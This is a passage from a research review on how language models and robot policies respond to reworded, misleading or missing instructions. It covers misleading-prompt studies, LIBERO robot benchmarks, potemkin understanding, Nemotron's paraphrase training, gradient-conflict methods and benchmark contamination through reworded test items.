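Testing without examples removes that problem, but most of the models did only slightly better than chance. The exceptions were the T0 models, whose instruction tuning had included no entailment tasks. The 3-billion-parameter version did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. The 11-billion-parameter version did better with proper instructions than with irrelevant or extremely misleading ones, but not significantly better than with moderately misleading ones. T0++, which is the same size but was trained on more datasets, was the only model that did significantly better with proper instructions than with any of the other four categories.

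Even T0++ did suspiciously well with some of the bad instructions. When asked whether the text was grammatical, it scored 78 per cent, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences are grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7 per cent. T0++ also scored 72 per cent when the only text between the two sentences was a complaint about inflections in Middle English. Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person doing the same.

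The answer words mattered more than the instruction. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points lower when it had to answer "no" for entailment and "yes" otherwise. The smaller T0 learned more slowly from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog" as answers than from a misleading one with "yes" and "no", although a person would need only a few examples to learn that "cat" means yes.

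The models may have ignored the instructions. Webson and Pavlick argue against this because removing the text lowered scores a great deal. But the irrelevant templates also differed from the null ones in form. The one about bonito flakes puts the hypothesis in quotation marks and adds a question mark, which is enough to suggest a yes-or-no judgement. Webson and Pavlick also found that punctuation had a large effect on the irrelevant templates. A model could therefore have ignored the meaning of the added words and still responded to the form of the prompt.

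The scoring also made it hard to tell when a model was following the instruction. One of the researchers labelled 30 of the training items by hand and found 17 entailments but only one paraphrase. A model that followed the instruction about paraphrases would say "yes" to one item and "no" to the other 29. Scored on entailment, it would get 14 of the 30 right, which is about what it would get by guessing.

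### The same instructions given to people

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do much worse with irrelevant or misleading instructions than with proper ones. Webson, Loo and colleagues tested that assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023).

For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentence pairs on which entailment and the other task have opposite answers. In one pair, the first sentence explains that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, and the second calls a female rabbit a buck. The sentences share many words, but the second does not follow from the first. Someone who follows the instruction to judge shared words therefore scores 0 on entailment, while someone who judges entailment anyway scores 1.

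Of the test's 194 items, 60 had proper instructions, 50 had misleading ones, 60 had irrelevant ones and 24 had none. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave 597 responses. The researchers excluded people who finished implausibly fast and analysed the remaining 504 responses. Each person saw only one test item, followed by four control questions, so nobody could work out the purpose of the test from earlier items.

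People mostly did what the misleading instructions asked. When asked whether the two texts had the same meaning, they scored 0 on entailment. With the same instruction, T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1, as if they had been asked about entailment, and Flan-T5 11B and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6. Across all ten misleading instructions, GPT-4 came closest to people, but its scores varied widely from one instruction to another.

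Part of that variation may come from a preference for one of the two answers. Each misleading instruction was tested on only five items, and for at least eight of the ten instructions, all five items had the same correct answer. Following the instruction meant answering "no" every time for the question about sameness of meaning, and "yes" every time for the one about shared words. A model that tended to answer "yes" would therefore appear to ignore the first instruction and follow the second.

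People did not always follow the instructions either. Only 238 of the 504 got both control questions on the misleading tasks right, which corresponds to about 69 per cent correct per question if their mistakes were independent. These 238 followed the misleading instruction on the test item more strictly than the whole group.

People and models behaved alike when given irrelevant instructions. People scored 79 per cent on entailment when they read the complaint about Middle English, the same text with which T0++ had scored a surprising 72 per cent. On the new items, T0++ and Flan-T5 scored 83 per cent, GPT-4 75 and GPT-3.5 67. People apparently treat entailment as the default task when they have no usable question, so the same behaviour in a model is not evidence that it fails to understand instructions. Webson and colleagues note that entailment may be an unusually natural default, and they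 did not repeat the test with another task.

They also ran a small pilot in which students answered 32 items under the same instruction, and some saw the correct answer after each item. One student, whose instruction asked about paraphrases, soon switched to judging entailment and accurately described the change in a later survey. So people can also learn from labelled examples to disregard a misleading instruction, which is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from how quickly the models in the earlier study learned.

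All the models in these two studies date from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4's results suggest that models were getting better at following unexpected instructions, but the researchers could not say why because OpenAI had disclosed too little about how it trained GPT-4.

### Robots that know the task from the scene

In robot control, a tester can see which task a model carries out when it doesn't follow its instruction. LIBERO is a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The model that controls the arm, called a policy, takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements. LIBERO's four suites have ten tasks each, and the usual test repeats the training instructions word for word.

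The suites differ in how much information the instruction adds to the image. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the policy needs the instruction to know whether to turn on the stove or open a drawer. In the Object suite, the arm has to put a named grocery item in a basket, but each task has its own arrangement of objects. In the Spatial suite, the arm always has to put a black bowl on a plate, and the tasks vary in which bowl it should take. Each task in the Long suite has its own scene and usually several steps.

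*LangForce* (2026) trained a policy on images alone, without instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removed the instruction at test time from three policies that had been trained with instructions. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results for one of those three, π0, when a generic command such as "do something" replaces every instruction.

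| Success rate (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on images alone | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no instruction | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5, no instruction | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0, no instruction | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| π0, generic command | 29.2 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 30.2 |

With their proper instructions, the three trained policies succeed 85 to 99 per cent of the time on every suite. Three of the four suites can therefore hardly show whether a policy uses its instruction. On Goal, success without an instruction falls to about one in ten, which is what a policy would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks.

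π0's low scores do not prove that it reads its instructions. An empty or generic instruction is unlike anything in its training and may simply disrupt it. When Fang and colleagues asked π0 for a different object in the Object scenes, it never completed the task in the instruction, and it completed the scene's usual task 45.0 per cent of the time. That is more often than it did so with no instruction at all.

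### Measuring how much a policy relies on its instruction

Li and colleagues avoided the problem of unfamiliar text by using another task's training instruction. The scene, the starting position and the criterion for success stayed the same, so the policy could succeed only if it did the scene's usual task despite the instruction. They calculated

language share = (success with the correct instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the correct one

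On Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96.8 per cent of the time with the correct instruction and 74.4 per cent with the wrong one, which gives a language share of 23 per cent. The table compares these shares with the effect of a paraphrase. It also includes the older OpenVLA, which has the same underlying language model as OpenVLA-OFT but no wrist camera.

| Suite | OpenVLA: share | OpenVLA: paraphrase effect | OpenVLA-OFT: share | OpenVLA-OFT: paraphrase effect | π0.5: share | π0.5: paraphrase effect |
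|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97% | −38.0 | 23% | −1.0 | 27% | −1.2 |
| Object | 99% | −15.6 | 2% | −1.6 | 67% | +1.0 |
| Goal | 100% | −36.8 | 100% | −10.4 | 100% | −7.2 |
| Long | 100% | −19.0 | 8% | −3.0 | 39% | −4.0 |

The paraphrase effects are in percentage points. For OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, only the losses on Goal are clearly different from zero.

A model's score can stay stable under paraphrase whether or not the model uses the instruction. Rewording barely changed OpenVLA-OFT's score on Object, but the model also put the usual item in the basket 96.4 per cent of the time when the instruction named another one, compared with 98.0 per cent when the instruction was correct. A paraphrase could therefore lower its score there by at most 1.6 points, assuming it does no more harm than an instruction for the wrong task. π0.5's score on Object was just as stable, although two thirds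 of its success there depended on the instruction.

The Goal suite allows the fairest comparison of the policies, because all three scored 0 there with the wrong instruction. When the instruction was paraphrased, the older OpenVLA lost 48 per cent of its success rate, while OpenVLA-OFT lost only 10 per cent and π0.5 lost 7 per cent. On this suite, the two stronger policies use the instruction and cope with most rewordings of it.

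Li and colleagues conclude that rewording hurts a policy's performance only when the policy relies heavily on the instruction. The averages in the table fit this conclusion, but the results for single tasks support it less consistently. Over all 120 combinations of policy and task, the correlation between language share and the effect of a paraphrase was −0.48, so greater reliance went with greater loss. Much of this correlation may come from the older OpenVLA, which relied on the instruction in nearly every task and performed much worse after rewording. Within π0.5's 40 tasks, the correlation was only −0.18 and not significant.

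The wrong instruction was also sometimes impossible to carry out. In the Long suite, it always involved something missing from the scene, so OpenVLA-OFT could not have followed it in the 8 per cent of cases where it did the usual task. In the Object suite, the named item was missing for four of the ten tasks. On the other six, OpenVLA-OFT still did the usual task 96.0 per cent of the time.

### What the robot did instead

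The language share is an upper limit on how much a policy follows instructions, because a wrong instruction might confuse the policy and stop it from doing the usual task without getting it to do the instructed one.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, separated these cases by checking each attempt against the goals of every task in the suite. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT completed the task in the swapped instruction 97 per cent of the time, with either the original sentence or a paraphrase. With some words missing, it completed the task 67 per cent of the time. With gibberish or an empty instruction, it carried out the same default task, such as turning on the stove, on every item. On Object, it did the task in the swapped instruction at most 1 per cent of the time and the usual task at least 97 per cent of the time.

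So the same architecture behaves as if it follows instructions in one suite and guesses from the input in another. Each suite has its own trained version of OpenVLA-OFT, but a single policy trained on all four suites showed much the same difference, completing the instructed task 98 per cent of the time on Goal and never on Object.

π0.5 fits none of the three imagined models on Object. Under a swapped instruction, it did the new task 28 per cent of the time, the usual task 30 per cent and neither of them 42 per cent. Li and colleagues' measure gave it a language share of 67 per cent on this suite. Judging by these figures, less than half of that share is obedience, and the rest is failure to do anything useful.

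Fang and colleagues set a harder test, LIBERO-CF, with 50 new tasks in familiar scenes. All the tasks are physically possible, but the policies were not trained on them in those scenes.

| Policy | Completed the new task | Completed the scene's old task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

A policy could understand the request and still fail these tasks because it cannot perform the movements, but that would not explain why it completes the old task instead. Fang and colleagues also recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, which requires much less skill. OpenVLA-OFT touched it in 4.7 per cent of attempts and π0.5 in 30.8 per cent.

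To test how much the old task interfered with the new ones, the researchers removed the old task's object from some of the scenes and left the instructions unchanged. Average success rose from 20 to 40 per cent. The policies could therefore do more of the new tasks than their first scores suggested, but they tended to reach for the object they had learned to pick up in that scene.

These differences between suites also help to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that removing the instruction made little difference to OpenVLA-OFT on Object, and concluded that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely". Their own results do not support so broad a claim, because the older OpenVLA's success fell from 76.5 to 26.8 per cent when they reworded the instructions, which could not happen if it ignored them. They also report that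 removing the instruction significantly reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success only on the Long suite, whereas Fang and colleagues measured 85.0 per cent success on Long and 10.0 on Goal.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, report that policies are severely sensitive to small rewordings, yet make nearly the same movements when the instruction is a string of random letters. A policy can show both behaviors if the tests come from different suites. The random letters replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket, which is an Object task, so the scene was enough to identify it. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the arm still reached for the place where the dressing usually stood.

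### Why the instruction loses its influence

Xie and Alanwar found evidence against the obvious explanation, that a policy learns to disregard an instruction that adds nothing to the scene. They trained two versions of OpenVLA on the Goal suite, one of them with a coloured square painted in the corner of every training image, using a different colour for each task. That policy could have learned to rely on the colour and ignore the words, but it followed a swapped instruction 92 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for the version trained without squares. Removing the square at test time made little difference.

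The researchers suggest that the model relied more on the instruction because it could already process language before this training. The scene may have a similar advantage in the Object suite, because the vision part of the model already represents the layout of objects. The only evidence besides the failed experiment with the squares is a pattern across three suites, so the cause remains uncertain.

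Training on more wordings could make a policy steadier across paraphrases either by improving how it uses the instruction or by teaching it to ignore the instruction. Li and colleagues used the misleading instruction to check which had happened. They gave the older OpenVLA further training on 210 paraphrases of the Spatial instructions. Before this, it scored 38 points lower with a paraphrase than with the original wording. Afterwards it scored 2 points higher with a paraphrase, a difference that could be chance. Its language share stayed at 97 per cent, so it had not become stable by ignoring the instruction. A control version, given the same amount of further training on the original wordings only, still scored 32 points lower with a paraphrase.

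It is less clear whether the trained policy became too tolerant. On the paraphrases that the team's human reader had judged to change the task, it lost only 1.9 points, while the control version lost 40.2. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the policy was missing real differences in what the instructions asked for or the reader had been too strict in judging them to be different.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

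A model may try to follow an instruction but fail because it cannot apply one of the concepts in it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme. Rewording the request for a definition would not expose this failure, because the model could define the scheme correctly every time.

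The researchers start from the reason why exams work for people. An exam covers only a tiny share of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule those out. To put this formally, let an interpretation f of a concept label every relevant example or statement as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions that has this property:

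if f is an interpretation a person might hold, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on all of S but disagrees with it somewhere else. The name comes from the story of Potemkin's sham villages. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, a set of questions that works for people may be inadequate for models.

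To test for this, the researchers used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models, which date from 2024 or early 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write its own, and edit text so that it did or did not fit the concept.

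The models failed 40 per cent of the writing tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. In classification, they got about 27 or 28 per cent of the examples wrong. The researchers report this as a rate of 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that guessing between yes and no would give 1.

In a further test, each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether the text was an example. With the same doubling undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases and o3-mini in under 2 per cent. A model that consistently applied one wrong definition of a slant rhyme would not contradict itself, so for at least some models the problem was inconsistent use of a concept.

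The study's main weakness is that it has no human scores on these tasks. Its argument depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it, but many students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and still misjudge an example. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the models made mistakes no person who understood the concept would make, and they print some of them, but selected examples cannot show how often people would fail. Webson and Pavlick had also relied on a plausible assumption about people, and it turned out to be wrong for irrelevant instructions.

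The researchers also considered the objection that one definition is too weak a test. They added classification questions that the model had to answer correctly to the keystone set, but this predicted later success only slightly better. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten further questions correctly. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each question right would pass that test only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the strict pass mark may hide a good deal of improvement.

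Their automated method is harder to interpret. Each model wrote new questions related to MMLU questions it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its own answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers on request and graded those. In 31 per cent of cases, the grade was not the expected one. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the method misses cases where a model makes a mistake and then approves it. But the method also counts disagreements caused by arithmetic slips or ambiguous questions as misunderstandings.

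The two tests of self-agreement also give quite different results for the same models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most about their own examples, but they had two of the three lowest failure rates on the self-graded questions. o3-mini almost never contradicted itself on the examples but got an unexpected grade on a third of the questions. If both tests measured how well a model understands concepts, their results should have agreed more closely.

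## Training models on varied instructions: Nemotron and controlled studies

Developers can train a model on many wordings of the same instruction so that rewording affects its answers less. This helps users, but it also changes the meaning of a stable score across a benchmark's paraphrases.

Instruction tuning already used varied wordings in 2021, when Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. Language models can now write thousands of such wordings, and NVIDIA has published its procedure for making and using them.

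### NVIDIA's procedure for Nemotron 3 Nano

NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Nano, an openly downloadable model with 30 billion parameters, in December 2025. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) report in *NeMo Data Designer* that the accuracy of early Nemotron checkpoints, versions saved during training, changed by as much as 15 percentage points on the same questions depending on the wording of the prompt.

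*Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity* (Nathawani, 2026) gives an example in which the score was 82 per cent with "Select the best answer", 78 with "Choose the correct option" and 74 with "Which of the following is true?" The last is not a strict paraphrase, since many multiple-choice questions do not ask which statement is true. Nathawani attributes the differences to scoring failures, in which models could solve the problem but put the answer in the wrong form. NVIDIA addressed this by changing the training. Hua and colleagues, who explained much of the earlier evidence in the same way, changed the scoring instead.

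The procedure divides a prompt into a preamble, which tells the model what to do, the problem itself, and a format instruction, which fixes the form of the answer. Only the preamble, the format instruction and the order of the parts vary. The published version is for multiple-choice questions:

1. Researchers write five preambles and ten format instructions by hand, which combine into 50 starting points. Each format instruction comes with a search pattern that a program can use to find the answer in a reply.
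2. A program picks a style at random from three sentence types, five tones, three levels of strictness, three lengths, three subject areas and eight arrangements of the parts. This gives 3,240 combinations.
3. A language model, Qwen3 235B, writes a preamble in that style, rewords the format instruction and arranges both around a gap for the problem.
4. The same model checks whether the format instruction enforces the format, whether it fits the search pattern and whether the whole prompt reads coherently. It also rates the preamble from 0 to 3. Between 15 and 20 per cent of the prompts fail at least one of the three yes-or-no checks.
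5. A script puts existing training questions into the prompts. A quarter of the questions get one standard prompt, and the rest get a random prompt from the generated pool.

The search patterns also make the prompts usable in reinforcement learning, because a program can find and reward a correct answer in whichever format the prompt specifies.

Nathawani's sample configuration has a million training records and a pool of 1,000 generated prompts. If every record were multiple choice, the standard prompt would appear 250,000 times and each generated prompt about 750 times. Nathawani reports that this mix of 25% standard and 75% generated prompts worked well in internal tests. Too many standard prompts leave the model fragile, and too few make it worse at the official format. The note gives no scores for other mixes.

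The checks in step 4 are weaker than those a benchmark needs. None of them checks whether the new preamble means the same as the original. The same model also writes and judges the preambles, although Greco and colleagues advise using separate models where possible to reduce shared blind spots. A faulty preamble probably does less harm in training than in a test, because the answer attached to it is still correct. But the model being trained may learn from such examples that it can ignore the preamble.

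### How stable the finished model is

Greco and colleagues report that this training roughly halved the variation across prompts on four benchmarks, but they don't give the figures before and after. NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), compares the finished model with two other open models. It reports standard deviations across prompts, presumably in percentage points, after averaging eight runs of each prompt.

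| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3 30B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.46 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

Nemotron is very stable by this measure, but the table does not include a Nemotron trained without the varied prompts, so it cannot confirm the halving. Nemotron and Qwen3 both average about 0.6, so the table does not show that NVIDIA's mix works better than whatever Qwen3's developers did.

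Figures this low are also close to what chance alone could produce. If a model's score varies by 1.2 points between runs with the same prompt, averaging eight runs reduces the variation to 1.2/√8, or 0.42 points. The model would then match Nemotron's figure on GPQA even if wording had no effect, so the difference between 0.4 and 0.6 means little.

The test prompts varied in wording, level of detail, the position of the problem and the answer format, and the training prompts varied in almost exactly the same ways. The results are therefore good evidence that the model handles the kinds of variation it was trained on, but weaker evidence about other kinds.

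### Training on one instruction

Training can make a model less sensitive to wording even if it uses only one wording. Choi, whose product-search results appear earlier, ran a larger experiment on deciding whether a passage answers a search query. Choi trained each model on 10,000 query-passage pairs, always with the same instruction, then tested it with ten other instructions for the same task. GPT-5.5 drafted the ten instructions, and Choi screened them by hand.

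The models ranked passages for each query. The table gives scores out of 100, which are higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. Instruction A is short, and instruction B adds a strict definition of relevance.

| | Mean before | Mean after A | Mean after B | Standard deviation before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 37.5 | 52.4 | 50.2 | 9.05 | 2.65 | 2.99 |
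| Qwen3 4B | 63.8 | 72.4 | 71.0 | 3.32 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.0 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.89 |

Instruction sensitivity fell by 54 to 71 per cent in the two smaller models, largely because scores rose most on the worst wordings. Training on A raised the smallest model's score from 20.0 to 48.0 when the instruction was just "Does the passage answer the query?" followed by the two permitted answers.

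The 8B model was already fairly stable, and neither change in its sensitivity was distinguishable from zero. But the difference between the two training instructions was reliable, and a third instruction, also more detailed than A, gave much the same result as B. Most of the increase in sensitivity after training on B comes from that same short question, on which the score fell from 70.2 to 69.0. Without that question, the standard deviation is about 1.3 both before and after training. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar but statistically uncertain difference between A and B, and Mistral 7B's sensitivity hardly changed with either.

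The trained models' scores may be stable across paraphrases because the models have stopped using the instructions. After 10,000 examples of one task, a model may need little more than the query and passage to do it. All of Choi's test instructions ask for the same judgement, so the results don't show whether the trained models would still follow a request to do something else with the same passage.

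### Conflicts between wordings during training

In a thesis, Sadrieh compared methods that train on several wordings of an instruction at once. Sadrieh trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, whose task types were not in the training data.

The simplest method shuffles all the wordings of all the examples together and trains as usual. Among the methods that change only how wordings are arranged in training, it gave the highest average score on three of the four models. Across all four, it beat training on a single wording by 1.4 to 4.1 points. Part of this gain could come from extra training, since using several wordings per example meant several times as many training steps. However, Sadrieh saw no benefit from longer training in early tests. More wordings generally helped, with diminishing returns. Picking one good wording was unreliable,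 because the best wording for one model was also the best for another on only about 30 per cent of the datasets.

Shuffling did not reliably make a model's answers to individual items more consistent. Sadrieh looked for a cause in the gradients. Each training step uses a gradient, which gives every parameter a value showing whether it should go up or down to reduce the error, and how strongly. Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient for each wording of the same examples in Llama 3.2 1B. For 57 per cent of the parameters, at least two wordings gave values with opposite signs. Ordinary training averages the gradients, so opposite values partly cancel, and the average was about a fifth smaller in magnitude than a typical separate gradient.

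The conflict is milder than the 57 per cent figure suggests. With five wordings, roughly the average number here, random signs would conflict on 94 per cent of the parameters (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵). A parameter also counts as conflicting even if one of the opposing values is tiny. Overall, the gradients pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54.

To reduce the cancellation, Sadrieh adapted a technique for merging separately trained models. The adapted version, Prompt-TIES, works as follows:

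1. For each wording, set the smallest fifth of the gradient values to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining values and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the values with the same sign as the total, and use that average to update the parameter.

Suppose three wordings give a parameter the values +4, +2 and −3. Their ordinary average is +1. Because their sum is positive, Prompt-TIES drops the −3 and averages the other two, which gives +3. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops values at random in the first step and enlarges the rest to compensate.

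In the two small models, both methods roughly halved the variation in an item's score across wordings. They also gave the best average scores on Qwen3 0.6B, but lowered accuracy somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B. The advantage disappeared in the two 8B models, where training adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

The measure of variation leaves out items that a model fails under every wording, so that consistent failure does not count as stability. As a result, the average can improve when training makes a model worse on an item. An item that a model gets right under one wording in five has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, well above the 0.06 that the best methods averaged on the small models. If training makes the model fail that item under all five wordings, the item drops out and the average variance falls. Sadrieh examined six very unstable items and found that Prompt-TIES made the answer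 identical under every wording for four of them, including one that the model now always got wrong.

### Penalties for inconsistent answers

Two older methods add a second goal to training. PPCL penalises a model for giving different predictions under different wordings. For each example, it compares the model's next-token probabilities under every pair of wordings and adds the average difference to the training loss.

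On the Llama models, PPCL made predictions more consistent for new examples from the training datasets, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. It still had the best scores of any method on Llama 3.1 8B. On both Qwen models, it did worse than training on only the first template of each dataset. Testing PPCL only on examples like the training data would have made it look much better.

CoIN's second goal rewards the model for producing similar hidden states for the same example under different wordings, and different hidden states for different examples, even when they share a template. In Sadrieh's tests, CoIN achieved this at the end of the answer, where training applied the reward, but not at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered.

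Sadrieh then moved the reward to the end of the prompt in the two small models. The hidden states grouped by example as intended, but consistency did not improve, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points in one model and 4.4 in the other. Across methods, better grouping at the end of the prompt tended to go with higher accuracy, but rewarding the grouping directly did not raise accuracy. This is a reason for caution about the distances between hidden states that Sun and colleagues and Liu and Chu measured.

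No method came close to removing sensitivity to wording. The gap between scores on the best and worst wordings was still 34 to 57 per cent of the average score, depending on the model. The gap was smaller when Sadrieh scored the most probable answer option instead of the written reply, so part of the remaining gap probably came from the form of the answer.

Other remedies leave the model unchanged. In calibration, a tester sends the prompt with a meaningless input such as "N/A", records which answer the model favours, and corrects its later answers for that bias. A tester can also ask each question in several wordings and combine the answers, which takes several runs per question. Both remedies have to be applied every time the model is used, or the sensitivity to wording returns.

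*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compares four robustness methods, some of which involve further training, on the same eight models and 52 tasks. The tests vary phrasing and format without changing the meaning, and they check whether each method still works when the test material differs from the training material. PPCL's failure on new tasks shows why a comparison needs this check.

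### Training on reworded test items

The methods described so far reword the instructions around ordinary training questions. A developer can also train on reworded test questions, by accident or on purpose, which inflates the score without making the model better at the task. To show how much this can inflate scores, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a strong language model reword the items of three benchmarks, then trained models with 13 billion parameters on only the reworded versions.

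| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

These scores were about as high as those of GPT-4, then the leading model. The MMLU training went through the reworded items 16 times, which is more exposure than accidental contamination would usually involve.

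The standard check at the time searched the training data for runs of text shared with the test, such as 13 words for GPT-3 or 50 characters for GPT-4. A check of this type found none of the reworded items, partly because the procedure for making them has the model reword an item again whenever a check detects it. Ordinary rewordings may be easier to catch, but a developer who wanted to cheat could follow the same procedure.

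Searching by embedding similarity worked better, but no single threshold suited every subject. A threshold of 0.8 was about right for abstract algebra, where all the questions resemble one another, but missed reworded questions in sociology.

Yang and colleagues therefore used an embedding search to find the training texts closest to each test item, then had GPT-4 judge whether any of them was a rewording of the item. On English rewordings from three MMLU subjects, this method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.94 and 0.97. The test was fairly easy, because half of the pairs were questions matched at random.

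When they applied the method to public training sets, it found rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. This may have been unintentional, since a model trained on a benchmark can reword its problems when asked for training data. The risk grows as developers rely more on generated data, and Greco and colleagues list overlap with benchmarks among the things that users of NVIDIA's software should check separately.

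Someone who holds the training data can therefore find many reworded test items by searching for similar texts and having a model compare them. Outsiders usually don't have the data. Yang and colleagues called detection without it an open problem, and later experiments have not solved it. In Opoku and Banahene's simulated leak, most of the score gain carried over to new rewordings, so the gap between scores on the original and reworded items revealed little of the gain. If the training data contains the reworded version instead of the original, the gap could even reverse.

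Comparing published items with unpublished ones of the same difficulty avoids this problem, since a reworded old question does not give away the answer to a new one. But it takes many new questions. To detect a 10-point advantage four times out of five, at an accuracy of about 70 per cent, a tester needs roughly 330 items of each kind, and to detect a 5-point advantage, about 1,300. Yang and colleagues recommend new exams that testers use only once, like the problems in weekly programming contests.

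### What stability is worth after such training

Training for stability helps users, because most people do not know which phrasing a model handles best and should not have to. A model that scores the same with "Select the best answer" and "Choose the correct option" is more useful than one that loses four points when the wording changes, however it became stable. Stability also makes a benchmark with a single wording more trustworthy, because the score depends less on which wording the designers picked.

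The same training makes stability weaker evidence that a model understands its instructions. In NVIDIA's multiple-choice data, every preamble is an instruction to answer the question, so a model loses nothing by ignoring it. The model does have to read the format instruction, because the required format keeps changing. The training could therefore produce a model that follows format instructions closely and ignores the rest, and its score would stay stable under any number of new preambles. Nemotron may well not behave like this, since its training includes many other tasks, but a test made only of paraphrases could not show whether it does.

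Training for stability can make a stable score across paraphrases weaker evidence that a model follows instructions. In a hypothetical example, half of all models follow instructions and half guess the task from the input. Without such training, 90 per cent of the followers and 30 per cent of the guessers get stable scores, so a stable score raises the probability that a model is a follower from 50 to 75 per cent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75). If training raises the two rates to 95 and 80 per cent, a stable score raises the probability only to 54 per cent.

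A model trained on paraphrased instructions can still learn to use them. After Li and colleagues trained a robot policy on 210 paraphrases, its success depended on the correct instruction as much as before. Developers can also include some preambles that change the task, such as by requesting a wrong option, so that a model that ignores the preamble gets those items wrong. Training then rewards the model for using the whole instruction, and stable performance across paraphrases is stronger evidence that it does.

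### Wordings outside the training

Benchmark designers can keep some wordings unpublished and run models on them privately. A model that does well on the public wordings but worse on equally difficult private ones has probably become familiar with the public text. However, outsiders cannot repeat the test or check that the private wordings are equivalent, which matters because even filtered paraphrases often change the task. Designers can reduce this problem by publishing a digital fingerprint of the wordings at the start and the wordings themselves when they retire them, so that others can check the results later. Testing a company's model through its own service also reveals the private wordings to that company.

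Keeping a benchmark's paraphrases secret does little against training like NVIDIA's, though. Nemotron's developers trained the model on the general ways prompts differ, so they did not need the exact wordings. A private set of tidy, machine-written paraphrases would probably fall within the variation the model was trained on.

Mizrahi and colleagues used the students' instructions for BIG-bench Lite because wordings written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. But the next model may have trained on them, so the designers need new wordings for every round of testing, and a new set may be harder than the last. To make the rounds comparable, they can run some older models on both sets, as in the control for template recognition described earlier. Running five older models on ten new wordings and 1,000 items takes 50,000 answers per round. The older models must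 also remain available and unchanged, which in practice mostly means using downloadable ones.

A third safeguard is to use wordings that do not sound as if a language model wrote them. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and Claude wrote most of the paraphrases in the studies described so far, and Qwen3 wrote NVIDIA's training prompts. Benchmark and training wordings may therefore be similar even if neither team has seen the other's. People at work write half-sentences, put the request after a long pasted text, add irrelevant background and make typing errors. Sadrieh mentions typing errors as a kind of variation that templates leave out.

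Such wordings are the hardest to standardise. Reviewers will disagree more often about whether a careless request still describes the same task, and a lower score may only mean that the request was unclear. A second laboratory using the same procedure with different writers would get different wordings and somewhat different scores. If the wordings come from real conversations, privacy may also prevent publication. Designers who use them should publish the brief they gave the writers and report how much scores vary between writers, so that other laboratories can judge whether their results differ by more than a change of writers would explain.

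## Rewording checks on models of 2026

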